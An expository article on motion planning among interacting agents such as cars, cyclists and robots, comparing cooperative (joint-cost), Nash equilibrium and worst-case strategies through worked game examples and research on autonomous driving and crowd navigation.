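# Cooperative, Nash and worst-case strategies in motion planning among interacting agents

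## The planning problem and three assumptions about other agents

Motion planning is the branch of robotics and control engineering that deals with choosing a machine's trajectory, meaning the path it takes and when it reaches each point on that path. For a robot alone among walls and furniture, the clear answer is the best trajectory that reaches the goal without hitting anything. When another agent, such as a car, ship, cyclist or pedestrian, moves through the same space, there is no longer a clear answer, because each agent's best trajectory depends on what the other does, and the two usually can't discuss their plans.

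A planner breaks this circle by making an assumption about the other party. It can assume that everyone is trying to minimize one shared cost. It can assume that each party is minimizing its own cost, and look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans where no party would benefit from changing its plan alone. Or it can assume nothing about motives and prepare for the most harmful thing the other party could physically do. Two cars with the same brakes and destinations can behave quite differently under these three assumptions.

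An agent here is anything, human or machine, that chooses its own motion. *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, 2026) uses the word in a similar way. The ego agent is the one whose planner is under discussion.

### Describing two cars at a crossing

Two cars, A and B, are approaching an unmarked junction on perpendicular roads and will arrive at about the same time. To plan A's motion, an engineer has to specify what A can do and what its motion should achieve.

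What A can do starts from its state, the list of numbers that (together with all future inputs) settles how it will move. Hoogendoorn, Gavriilidou and colleagues (2021), in *Game theoretical framework for bicycle operations*, need only four numbers for a cyclist: two position coordinates X and Y, the speed v and the direction φ. The control is whatever the agent picks from moment to moment, here an acceleration a and a turning rate ω. The dynamics tie the two together:

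dX/dt = v cos φ,  dY/dt = v sin φ,  dv/dt = a,  dφ/dt = ω.

For N agents, stack all their states into one long vector x and write u_i for the control of agent i. In discrete time steps k the dynamics become

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u_1(k), …, u_N(k)).

Cars that do not touch have no mechanical effect on each other, so each car's part of x responds only to that car's control. The cars affect each other through costs and constraints.

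The cost J_i is a number that agent i tries to make small. For their cyclists, Hoogendoorn and colleagues add up the effort of accelerating and turning, the departure from the desired speed and direction, and the discomfort of being near other riders. The last term shrinks exponentially with distance. In the version of the model where riders attend mainly to what lies ahead, a rider straight in front counts fully and a rider straight behind counts for nothing. A general way to write such a cost, over a horizon of length T, is

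J_i = K_i(x(T)) + ∫ L_i(x, t, u_1, …, u_N) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to T. L_i is the running cost, and K_i is a terminal cost for the state in which the agent ends up. Hoogendoorn and colleagues also discount later costs, because a rider knows that her forecasts are less reliable further out. All N controls appear inside J_i. A's cost depends on what B does, and A does not control B.

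Engineers use constraints for requirements that are too important to trade against delay or comfort. Limits on braking and steering constrain each agent separately. The rule that two cars may not occupy the same space constrains them jointly, since any trajectory A chooses rules out some trajectories for B. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) expresses this compactly by writing the set of trajectories open to agent i as a function of all the other agents' trajectories. A Nash equilibrium under such joint constraints is called a generalised Nash equilibrium.

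Two cars whose shapes don't overlap may already be unable to avoid a collision. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the example of a car that is still several metres from a wall but will hit it however it brakes or steers. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. The region of such states extends roughly one braking distance from a wall, but for a moving obstacle it also depends on how the obstacle moves. The point at which A can no longer avoid hitting B therefore depends on what A assumes about B.

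A planner must also choose how far ahead to plan. A trip may last an hour, and optimising every encounter with strangers over that time is impractical. Peters describes the usual compromise, which is to plan the next 20 seconds or so, carry out the first part of the plan, observe where everyone actually is, and plan again. This is receding-horizon planning, and its best-known form is model predictive control (MPC). In most of their one-on-one simulations, Hoogendoorn and colleagues let the cyclists look 5 seconds ahead. Replanning keeps the computation manageable and corrects for errors in the model. However, a plan can be collision-free for its full 5 seconds and still end in an inevitable collision state, from which no manoeuvre can avoid a crash. To address this, Derajić adds a constraint on the last state of the plan.

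### Why a forecast is not enough

The simplest way to handle B is to forecast its trajectory and then compute A's best response, which is the best plan for A with B's plan held fixed. Peters calls this "predict-then-plan". The forecast can be as simple as assuming that B keeps its present velocity. *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which a constant-velocity forecast could outperform deep-learning predictors of pedestrian motion.

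The forecast of B is finished before A chooses, so nothing A does can change it, whereas real drivers react to each other. Suppose both cars use constant-velocity forecasts. A expects B to drive into the junction and brakes; B expects the same of A and brakes too. At the next replanning, each sees a slow car, expects it to stay slow, and accelerates. Sun and colleagues call this pattern a "reciprocal dance". It also occurs when two people meet in a corridor and sidestep the same way twice. A worse version, the freezing robot problem, occurs in crowds. A careful planner surrounds each pedestrian with a margin of uncertainty, and the margins merge until they block every route, so the only plan that still looks safe is to stand still.

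Better forecasting does not keep a robot from getting stuck in a crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot would get stuck even if it knew every other agent's trajectory exactly, because it would still swerve wide around people who would have made room for it. A pedestrian who steps aside for a robot follows one trajectory if the robot advances and another if it hangs back. A forecast that consists of a single trajectory cannot represent this difference, however accurate it is.

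In an early test reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a state-of-the-art planner that expected no cooperation from pedestrians behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that modelled cooperation. The cooperative planner did about as well as human teleoperators at densities near one person per square metre. A purely reactive method, of a type popular for museum tour-guide robots, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. The researchers were comparing their own planner with its rivals, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) similarly argues that two-step planners are too conservative because they overlook how others update their actions.

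So A has to plan its own motion and predict B's motion together. To do that, it must assume something about what B is trying to do.

### The three problems in symbols

From here on, u_i denotes the whole sequence of controls that agent i applies over the horizon, U_i the set of sequences it can physically apply, and u_−i the plans of all the other agents.

Joint-cost planning treats all the agents as one team:

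minimise over u_1, …, u_N:  μ_1 J_1 + μ_2 J_2 + … + μ_N J_N.

The weights μ_i are positive, add up to 1, and set how much each agent's cost counts. Solving this single optimisation problem gives a trajectory for every agent at once. Peters points out that agents who all minimise the same sum never nudge into a gap or block a rival, although real drivers do both.

A Nash equilibrium replaces the single problem with N linked ones. It is a set of plans u_1∗, …, u_N∗ such that, for every agent i and every alternative u_i in U_i,

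J_i(u_i∗, u_−i∗) ≤ J_i(u_i, u_−i∗).

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's plan is a best response to all the others. No agent can do better by changing only its own plan, but two agents might do better by changing theirs together. The equilibrium can also depend on whether a plan is a fixed schedule of actions (open-loop) or a rule that reacts to the current situation (feedback).

Worst-case planning, or min-max planning, uses only the ego agent's cost:

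minimise over u_i:  the maximum over u_−i of J_i(u_i, u_−i).

For each plan it might adopt, the ego agent computes the highest cost the others could impose on it, then adopts the plan for which that cost is lowest. Game theorists call this a security strategy because it guarantees that the ego agent's cost will not exceed the min-max value, whatever the others do within their physical limits.

### From pursuit games to mutual interest

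The mathematics of several agents steering one dynamic system began with the worst case. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, in 1948. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) dates his first paper on games of pursuit to November 1951. Isaacs studied two players, one chasing and one fleeing. The memorandum *Differential Games I* introduced the basic concepts through pursuit, battle and aiming games. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) examined how to define a differential game, a game whose state evolves by a differential equation. Revised versions of four such memoranda became the first four chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965).

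These games are zero-sum (J_1 + J_2 = 0), so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The distinction between cooperative, Nash and worst-case strategies then mostly disappears. No outcome can be better for both players than another, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium, when one exists, is also the min-max solution, so neither the pursuer nor the evader needs to know which kind of strategy the other follows.

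Two cars at a junction both want to avoid a crash, so their interaction is not zero-sum. Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-sum differential games*, dropped the zero-sum condition, allowed any number of players, and observed that it was then no longer obvious what properties a solution should have. They proposed three candidates, the noninferior, Nash equilibrium and minimax solutions. They also reworked a pursuit problem from 1965 with costs that no longer summed to zero, and found negotiated solutions that left both pursuer and evader better off than the usual equilibrium did.

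*Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr, 1969), a Harvard technical report, gives a fuller account. Starr had economics in mind and modeled dividend policy, advertising and wage bargaining, not vehicles avoiding one another. His definitions still apply to vehicles without change, and two of his remarks on them matter for traffic.

A set of plans is noninferior, or Pareto-optimal in economists' terms, if no other set is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Any minimum of the weighted sum above is noninferior, because a set of plans that was better for one player and worse for none would have a lower weighted sum. Trying every possible weighting is sure to find all the noninferior solutions only under certain conditions, such as when the costs and the sets of allowed plans are convex, and even then some appear only as limiting cases. A crossing is not convex, because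 either car may go first but the average of the two plans puts both cars in the junction together. The theory also does not choose the weights. Starr calls that choice the bargaining problem and says that it has no solution without further rules.

He also warns against calling a Nash equilibrium optimal, using the prisoners' dilemma as an example. Two prisoners each know enough to convict the other of a crime that carries 10 years, and without that evidence each will serve 2 years on a lesser charge. The prosecutor offers to halve the sentence of anyone who talks. Whatever the other does, talking halves a prisoner's own sentence, so both talk and serve 5 years each. Neither can shorten his sentence by changing his choice alone, but if both kept quiet, they would each serve only 2 years.

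### Go or yield

A small example shows the differences. Each car has only two plans, go or yield, and the costs are as follows, with A's first and B's second.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| A yields | 4, 0 | 5, 2 |

Each car loses 100 in a crash. Waiting is worse for A than for B, perhaps because A is travelling faster and has more speed to lose. If both stop, each loses a little more than if it alone had stopped, because they must then work out who goes first.

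Joint-cost planning with equal weights picks the lowest of four totals: 200 for the crash, 1 if A goes first, 4 if B goes first, and 7 if both yield. A therefore goes first. With weight μ on A's cost and 1 − μ on B's, the weighted total is 1 − μ if A goes first and 4μ if B goes first, so B gets priority only when μ is below one fifth. No choice of weights makes both cars yield, because each car has a lower cost in either order of passing than when both yield.

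A cell is a Nash equilibrium if neither car can lower its cost by changing only its own action. When A goes and B yields, A would raise its cost from 0 to 5 by yielding, and B would raise its cost from 1 to 100 by going, so this cell is an equilibrium. The cell where B goes and A yields is also an equilibrium, because A would raise its cost from 4 to 100 by going, and B would raise its cost from 0 to 2 by yielding. The crash and the standoff are not equilibria, because either car could lower its cost by yielding in the first case or by going in the second. The two equilibria have total costs of 1 and 4, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the one with the lower total.

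This gap is more serious than the difference between 1 and 4 suggests. If A and B each plan for the equilibrium they like best, both go, and the total is 200. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game because, as Starr notes, all equilibria have the same costs, and players who choose strategies from different equilibria are still at an equilibrium. These guarantees no longer hold once the players have some interests in common. Starr's example is a couple choosing between a football game and a fashion show, who would each rather go together than alone. Whoever commits first and announces it gets their way. A car signals the same kind of commitment by visibly holding its speed towards a junction.

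Under worst-case planning, A compares the highest cost in each row. Going could cost 100 and yielding 4 or 5, so A yields. B could face a cost of 100 by going and at most 2 by yielding, so it yields too. The total is 7, and each car is worse off than under either order of passing. Starr expected a player who prepares for the worst to incur much less than the guaranteed maximum, because the other players are concerned with their own costs and are unlikely to choose the most damaging combination of actions. Here, however, B chooses the action most damaging to a yielding A, which is to yield too, because B is also preparing for the worst.

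The loss occurs because both agents are cautious. If only B plans for the worst and A knows it, A goes, and the total is 1. If only A plans for the worst and B knows it, B goes, and the total is 4. Worst-case planning ignores how likely a crash is, and the severity of the crash also matters little. If the cost of a crash were 6 instead of 100, both worst-case planners would still yield, since 6 is more than both 5 and 2.

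### What each assumption requires

The three strategies ask for very different knowledge, and this often decides which of them an engineer can use.

| | Joint-cost planning | Nash equilibrium | Worst-case planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in Starr and Ho | noninferior | Nash equilibrium | minimax |
| Costs the planner must know | everyone's | everyone's | its own |
| What else it needs | an agreement on the weights that the agents will keep | others who also play the equilibrium, and the same one | the others' physical limits |
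| Result at the crossing | A first (total 1) | A first or B first (total 1 or 4) | both yield (total 7) |

The noninferior solutions require an agreement. Starr recommends them for players who can settle on a joint plan beforehand and trust one another to follow it. Vehicles with a radio link might manage that, but a car and a pedestrian who have never met cannot. A planner that uses a noninferior solution anyway relies on a guess that the pedestrian shares its weights.

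A Nash planner doesn't need the agreement, but it still has to know what the other agents want. Starr assumed that every player knew every rival's cost function, and left the case where players must infer it from observed behaviour to future research. Much of Peters's dissertation, written 57 years later, is about that inference. Peters notes that chess players all know the rules and their opponent's goal. A driver, however, may not know where another car is heading or how much of a hurry its driver is in.

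Worst-case planning needs the least information. A must know only its own cost and the set U_B of actions that B's engine, brakes and steering allow. An engineer can measure or bound these hardware limits without a theory of the driver. But the guarantee becomes less useful as U_B grows. Starr warns that the min-max cost is infinite in some reasonable games. This could happen in traffic if B is able to ram A whatever A does, because every plan then has the same worst case and the method cannot choose among them.

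### Two meanings of "cooperative"

The word "cooperative" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because it has two meanings and authors seldom say which they intend.

In the strict sense, "cooperative" refers to joint-cost planning. Lin and Tian (2025) use the word this way in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*. For them, vehicles in a cooperative driving game communicate or coordinate to optimise a shared outcome, as when a group of trucks drives in close formation, while in a non-cooperative game each vehicle acts independently and may not trust the others.

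In the loose sense, "cooperative" means only that the ego agent expects the other to help avoid a collision. In the cycling model of Hoogendoorn and colleagues, a cooperative rider assumes that the oncoming rider dislikes closeness as much as she does and will therefore swerve too, but she still minimises her own effort. The alternatives in the model are to assume an opponent who holds speed and course, or a "demon" who tries to get as near as possible. Hoogendoorn and colleagues class the cooperative rider as risk-prone, since she relies on a stranger with whom she has no agreed plan.

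Sun and colleagues argue that methods that give people and robots one joint objective take cooperation for granted. In their view, cooperation in a crowd emerges from individuals who each pursue their own objective, which depends on what the others do. This happens in the go-or-yield example, in the equilibrium where A goes first. A relies on B to give way, and B does so at a cost of 1 because the alternative would cost it 100. An observer would call B cooperative, though B has given A's cost no weight.

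The ambiguity also limits what one can conclude from experiments. The crowd trials in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* compared a planner that expected help from people with one that expected none, and the first was much safer. This is good evidence for taking people's reactions into account, but it doesn't show whether a robot should model people as minimising a shared cost or as each minimising their own.

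## The case for minimising everyone's cost together

Two cars approach each other on a street narrowed by obstacles. If both slow down and steer aside slightly, neither has to stop. Kessler (2022) opens *Cooperative Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Mixed-Integer Programming* with a scene like this and argues that human drivers resolve such situations by cooperating. They also let others merge onto a motorway and give up their right of way at narrow junctions, which makes traffic fairer and more efficient. Kessler wants automated cars to cooperate in the same way.

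People who favour joint-cost planning generalise from such cases. They argue that selfish plans cause unnecessary delay and risk even when every agent predicts the others perfectly, and that minimising the sum of everyone's costs removes both.

### A head-on meeting

Suppose two agents meet head-on on a path. Agent 1 swerves sideways by x1 and agent 2 by x2, in opposite directions, and they would like a total clearance of 1. Each has the cost

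J_i = x_i² + (1 − x1 − x2)².

The first term is the effort of swerving. The second is the discomfort of passing too close, which both agents feel equally.

Holding x2 fixed and setting the derivative of J_1 with respect to x1 to zero gives x1 = (1 − x2)/2, and by symmetry x2 = (1 − x1)/2. At the Nash equilibrium, both conditions hold, so each agent swerves by 1/3. The clearance then falls short by 1/3, and each agent's cost is 1/9 + 1/9, or 0.222.

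The joint planner minimises

J_1 + J_2 = x1² + x2² + 2(1 − x1 − x2)².

The shortfall now counts twice, because it adds to both agents' costs. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a swerve of 0.4 each and a shortfall of 0.2. Each agent's cost is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, which is 10% lower than at the equilibrium.

Both agents can do better than the Nash equilibrium because, at that point, swerving slightly further barely raises an agent's own total cost but clearly lowers the other's. If both do it, both gain. Starr thought that players could almost always find a plan that beats the Nash equilibrium for all of them. Seierstad (2011), in *Pareto improvements of Nash equilibria in differential games*, adds that in two-person games such improvements are usually possible when the equilibrium strategies lie inside the allowed range, not at its limits. A car already braking as hard as it can, for example,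 cannot help the other by braking slightly harder.

### What the weights do

Swerving by 0.4 each is one of many noninferior, or Pareto-optimal, plans. If agent 1's cost has weight μ and agent 2's has weight 1 − μ, the minimum of the weighted sum is at

x1 = (1 − μ) / (1 + μ(1 − μ)),  x2 = μ / (1 + μ(1 − μ)).

With equal weights, each agent swerves by 0.4. With μ = 0.6, agent 1 swerves by 0.32 and agent 2 by 0.48, and their costs are 0.142 and 0.272. This plan is also Pareto-optimal, but agent 2's cost would be only 0.222 at the Nash equilibrium, so it has every reason to refuse. Both agents have lower costs than at the equilibrium only if μ lies between about 0.467 and 0.533. A Pareto-optimal plan can therefore leave one agent worse off than the equilibrium would, and in this example a fairly small bias in the weights is enough to cause this.

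### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of inefficiency from selfish planning is the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any joint plan. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) credits Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou with introducing it in 1999. In the meeting example it is 0.444/0.40, or 1.11. In the go-or-yield example, the worse equilibrium, where B goes first, has a total cost of 4 and the joint minimum is 1, so the price of anarchy is 4.

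These two losses have different causes. The crossing has two equilibria, one of which is the joint minimum, and the loss comes from ending up in the other. The meeting has only one equilibrium, and it is not the joint minimum.

The largest possible price of anarchy depends on the kind of game. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) gives the classical limit of 4/3 for road networks in which delay rises linearly with traffic. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) proves that planning games have no such limit. Among its 88 games with a positive optimum, the largest price of anarchy was 5, in a game where four travellers had a total cost of 10 at the worst equilibrium and 2 at the optimum.

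That proof is less alarming than it sounds, because the size of the loss is often more informative than the ratio. The game in the proof has an optimum of 4ε and an equilibrium of 3 + 4ε, so as ε shrinks, the ratio grows without limit while the loss stays at 3. The ratio can also understate a loss, as Shilov and colleagues point out. If each car at the crossing had already lost 10 in a traffic jam, the totals would be 24 and 21, and the price of anarchy would drop from 4 to 1.14 although nothing at the junction had changed.

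### Where the waste appears in motion plans

Li and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Path Planning Games*, compared selfish and joint plans for simulated robots. Each agent's cost is

J_i = wT_i + (1 − w)G_i,

where T_i is the expected number of time steps to the goal and G_i falls as the agent's margin against collision grows. The number w sets how much speed matters relative to safety.

To approximate a Nash equilibrium, they fixed every trajectory except one, solved for that agent's best response, moved on to another agent, and repeated. This converged in their experiments but is not guaranteed to. For the cooperative plan, they solved a single optimisation problem, choosing all the agents' controls at once to minimise the sum of the J_i, subject to every agent's collision constraints.

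The agents were squares 15 units wide that could move up to 10 units per step along each axis, with random disturbances. In three of the four cases, two agents met head-on, travelled side by side or crossed at right angles. In the fourth, three agents crossed. The total cost at equilibrium was close to the cooperative minimum, but selfish agents reached their goals sooner and kept smaller safety margins than cooperative ones, often much smaller. The difference was largest in the head-on and side-by-side cases. In the crossings, it tended to be larger when the agents put more weight on speed.

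The meeting example has the same pattern. At equilibrium, its total cost is only 11% higher, but the shortfall in clearance is 67% larger (1/3 against 1/5). Li and Vorobeychik explain that each agent counts what a crash would do to itself and ignores that the crash also stops the other agent. Their safety measure is a margin derived from an upper bound on the probability of collision rather than a count of crashes, and all their agents cared equally about safety, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size on a road.

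### One optimisation for every car

Kessler, Esterle and Knoll (2020), in *Linear Differential Games for Cooperative Behavior Planning of Autonomous Vehicles Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, built a driving planner around the weighted sum. Each car's cost adds its squared distance from its desired trajectory and its squared jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The ego car's cost gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, which they call the cooperation factor, and the other cars share the remaining 1 − λ equally. The ego car is egoistic when λ is near 1 and fully altruistic when λ = 0, where it gives up its own goal but still obeys the constraints.

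Planning a crossing is not a convex problem, so an ordinary optimiser can get stuck on whichever order of passing it tries first. Kessler and colleagues avoid this by using yes-or-no variables to select, at every time step, at least one of four directions in which two cars must be far enough apart. The program can compare passing on the left with passing on the right and return the best plan overall, although the computing time can grow steeply with the size of the problem.

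In the negotiation test, two oncoming cars each have a preferred line down the middle of the road. The table gives each car's distance from that line, summed over all time steps.

| λ (weight on car 1) | Car 1 (m) | Car 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 33.9 | 20.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| 0.9 | 20.2 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 54.7 |

Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0 reduces car 2's cost by about half a metre and increases car 1's by more than 20 metres. Starr and Ho expected negotiators to reject any solution that ignored one player completely, and here such a solution is also very wasteful.

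The row for λ = 0.5 is more troubling because car 2 gives up about 5 metres more than car 1, even though the situation is symmetric and the weights are equal. The mirror-image plan would be about as good, so equal weights do not determine which car gives way. If each car ran this program separately, they might break the tie differently.

### Who sets the weights

An engineer chose λ in these tests, but two strangers on a road have no common engineer to choose it for them. A more basic problem is that adding up costs assumes that one unit of A's cost matters as much as one unit of B's. Shilov and colleagues point out that rescaling an agent's costs does not change its behaviour, so watching the agent cannot reveal the right scale. Multiplying all of B's costs at the crossing by 5, for example, leaves B's choices and the equilibria unchanged, but it switches the joint minimum from A going first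 (now a total of 5) to B going first (4).

One reply is to use a rule whose choice doesn't depend on how each agent's costs are scaled. The Nash product, a bargaining rule from economics that is separate from the Nash equilibrium, picks the plan with the largest product of the agents' savings relative to a fallback. Let the fallback be the standoff, where A's cost is 5 and B's is 2. If A goes first, A saves 5 and B saves 1, for a product of 5. If B goes first, A saves 1 and B saves 2, for a product of 2. The rule therefore picks A to go first. Multiplying B's costs by 5 changes the products to 25 and 10, so A still goes first.

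Someone still has to choose the fallback, which could be the status quo, an outside option or a minimum level of service. Each could favour a different agent. The choice of rule also matters in practice. In a case study of Zurich's road network, Shilov and colleagues found that the same tolls could look substantially more or less efficient depending on how comparable they assumed travellers' costs to be.

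### Why an agent would comply

Suppose the two agents in the meeting have agreed to swerve by 0.4 each. If agent 1 trusts agent 2 to do so, its best response is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, which lowers its cost from 0.20 to 0.18. Agent 2's cost rises to 0.25, above its Nash equilibrium cost. If agent 2 anticipates this, it cuts its own swerve to 0.35. Agent 1 then prefers 0.325, and the agreement breaks down as further adjustments bring both agents back to the Nash equilibrium of 1/3.

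The strongest reply is that some joint plans, such as A going first at the crossing, are themselves equilibria and need no enforcement. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (2026) proves that in one class of routing games, the joint plan with the lowest total cost is always a Nash equilibrium. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* presents a method that searches directly for the equilibrium with the lowest global cost, but acknowledges that the result may favour some robots and tempt others to defect. An older paper, *Path selection and coordination for multiple robots via Nash equilibria*, suggests choosing among equilibria by priority or by how much one robot sacrifices.

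Joint-cost planning is better justified when agents must decide who goes first than when they must decide how much effort each contributes. In the meeting, only enforcement, or a single owner who programs both agents, keeps the swerve at 0.4.

The case for cooperation also depends on how much worse the outcome is when agents refuse to cooperate. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, show that if the two vehicles in every pair have equal penalties for being close to each other, the equilibrium their method selects has a total cost at most twice the cooperative optimum. The method minimises a single function that counts each pair's closeness penalty once, while the true total counts it twice, once for each vehicle. In the meeting example, this function is x1² + x2² + (1 − x1 − x2)², which is smallest when each agent makes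 the Nash swerve of 1/3. The guarantee can weaken when one vehicle's closeness penalty is much larger than the other's. Hu and colleagues also object to assuming cooperation, since vehicles may differ in their preferences, priorities and attitudes to risk.

### Planning without communication

Kessler distinguishes coordination from cooperation. In coordination, one planner chooses everyone's behaviour and everyone carries it out. In cooperation, the ego car plans for everyone but executes only its own part. It uses the rest of the plan to predict what the others will do, but an uncooperative driver cannot be forced to follow it.

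A simulated race by Kessler and colleagues shows what can go wrong. They put a slightly faster ego car behind a rival that followed the ideal line and ignored the ego car. With the cooperation factor λ below 0.1, the ego car never overtook. At 0.3 it overtook late, at 0.8 early, and above 0.85 it eventually caused a crash. This factor sets both how much weight the ego car gives its own progress and how much it assumes the rival will sacrifice. At λ = 0.9 the planner assumed the rival would make room, but the rival kept to the ideal line.

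Defenders can fairly answer that the planner coped over most of the range. It tried to keep an extra 3 metres of distance, gave some of that up when its prediction failed, and replanned at every time step. But the ego car knew the rival's position, speed and preferred line exactly, and a single race is weak evidence about mixed traffic. Whether the cooperative model fits real drivers has to be tested separately. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (2023) used a cooperative game only among its connected cars. It handled human drivers with a level-k model, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about each other's reasoning.

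Cars with a radio link can exchange their goals and intended trajectories, which removes much of the guessing. Two recent planners use such links to divide up the planning. In HMPC (2025), a roadside computer chooses the order in which cars merge, while each car plans its own trajectory. DCIMPC (2026) splits a joint trajectory problem into parts that connected cars solve in parallel. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) cover both in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a review of about 400 publications, and find that the evidence in this field still comes mostly from simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

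### Traffic rules and central controllers

Traffic rules are an agreement that strangers already share. A small example in *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* shows how much a rule can achieve. Three places form a triangle, and two travellers start from each, one heading to each of the other two. If all six take the direct road, every road carries two travellers in opposite directions, and each traveller incurs a cost of 1 for the encounter. No traveller can do better by changing route alone. If all six go round the triangle in the same direction, nobody meets anyone and the total cost falls from 6 to 0. A one-way rule produces this outcome without anyone computing a joint plan.

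Rules work less well when they don't determine who has priority, as in Kessler's example of a blocked road, where the drivers have to negotiate. Rules also seldom specify how far each car should swerve, which is the point on which the agreement in the meeting example broke down.

A controller at the junction could fill these gaps if everyone obeyed it. Koopmann, Puch and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, designed one for junctions with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers, and concluded that it could not directly control them all. Partly for legal reasons, they also left every driving decision to the vehicle itself. Their controller therefore observes and predicts, and the connected cars use game theory to choose their manoeuvres.

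Newer proposals are designed to make compliance worthwhile. In *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025), a roadside unit lets vehicles through a junction in an order that depends on their timestamps. It can adjust the timestamps to steer self-interested vehicles towards better choices without charging them. In the routing problem of *When Competition Helps* (2025), however, a single central planner cannot guarantee the best outcome, and reaching it requires competition between several planners.

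Another option is to make only some of the cars cooperative. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) studies a ramp where entering and leaving traffic must weave past each other. Drivers' selfish lane choices consistently failed to minimise total delay, so the paper proposes adding connected cars that choose lanes for everyone's benefit. But the human drivers still choose what is best for themselves and adjust to what the altruistic cars do. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that adding such cars can lower the total cost, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the road network and the costs.

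## The case for assuming that others follow their own interest

When altruistic cars join a busy ramp, the human drivers around them still choose the lanes that suit themselves. Supporters of Nash planning expect road users everywhere to behave this way. One driver is late for work, another is looking for a parking space, and a cyclist wants to keep her momentum. They have no instruction to minimise a common sum, but they watch one another and react.

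### Forecasts that hold up when everyone believes them

Suppose both cars at the crossing receive a forecast of what each will do. If the forecast is that both yield, A expects B to stop, so A goes and the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is that A goes and B yields, each car does best by doing that, so the forecast holds. In the head-on meeting, a forecast of the joint plan would also be wrong, while a forecast of the equilibrium swerve of 1/3 would hold.

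A Nash equilibrium is the only forecast from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. Any other forecast implies that at least one agent will pass up a plan that is better for it. The argument's weakness is that it assumes everyone believes the same forecast, without explaining how strangers come to share one.

Starr and Ho (1968), in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, give another reason for using the Nash equilibrium: players who cannot make binding agreements need a "secure" solution, meaning one from which no player can gain by deviating alone. (This is not the security strategy of worst-case planning.) They also show what such players give up, using a game with two identical rounds. At the equilibrium, each player has a cost of 4 per round. In two other outcomes, one player has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 5. If the players took turns, each would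 have a total cost of 5 instead of 8. But the player due to take the cost of 5 in the second round can reduce it to 4 by breaking the deal, so the arrangement depends on trust. Two drivers who meet once at a junction cannot take turns in this way because they have no second round.

Nash planning also does not require weighing one agent's costs against another's, since rescaling B's costs leaves the equilibria unchanged. It requires information about how B ranks its own options and risks, but not about how many seconds of A's delay are worth one second of B's.

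A planner that assumes others follow their own interest can still expect help from them without assuming they are altruistic. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of merging into dense traffic, which works only if others make space. The driver behind will make space because she would rather brake than crash.

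### When one car's plan limits the other's

The basic definition of a Nash equilibrium lets each agent choose from its own set of plans, whatever the others do. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, object that this is rarely true in traffic. If A will occupy the junction from second 3 to second 5, B cannot use any plan that puts it there during those two seconds. Writing the shared constraint as h(u_A, u_B) ≤ 0, the plans left to B are

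U_B(u_A) = { u_B in U_B : h(u_A, u_B) ≤ 0 },

and similarly for A. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each agent's plan is the cheapest of those that the other's plan leaves open.

An engineer could instead leave the sets unchanged and add a large penalty for a crash, such as the 100 in the go-or-yield example, but a big enough saving in time could then outweigh the penalty.

Shared constraints tend to increase the number of equilibria. If the discomfort term in the head-on meeting is replaced with a hard rule that x1 + x2 must be at least 1, each agent's only cost is its own effort, x_i². When agent 2 swerves by 0.3, agent 1 must swerve by at least 0.7 and has no reason to swerve further. Every split that adds up to 1 is a generalised equilibrium. The total cost ranges from 0.5, when the agents swerve equally, to 1, when one agent does all the swerving.

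The outcome then depends largely on which agents have to respect the constraint. If it binds only agent 1, the only equilibrium is for agent 2 to drive straight on and agent 1 to swerve by 1. Laine and colleagues consider such one-sided constraints realistic in some cases, such as on a motorway, where the car behind is responsible for not hitting the car in front. Making the ego car responsible for avoiding all collisions is probably safest, but it may then never merge. It is dangerous to assign that responsibility to the other cars if they don't know they have it.

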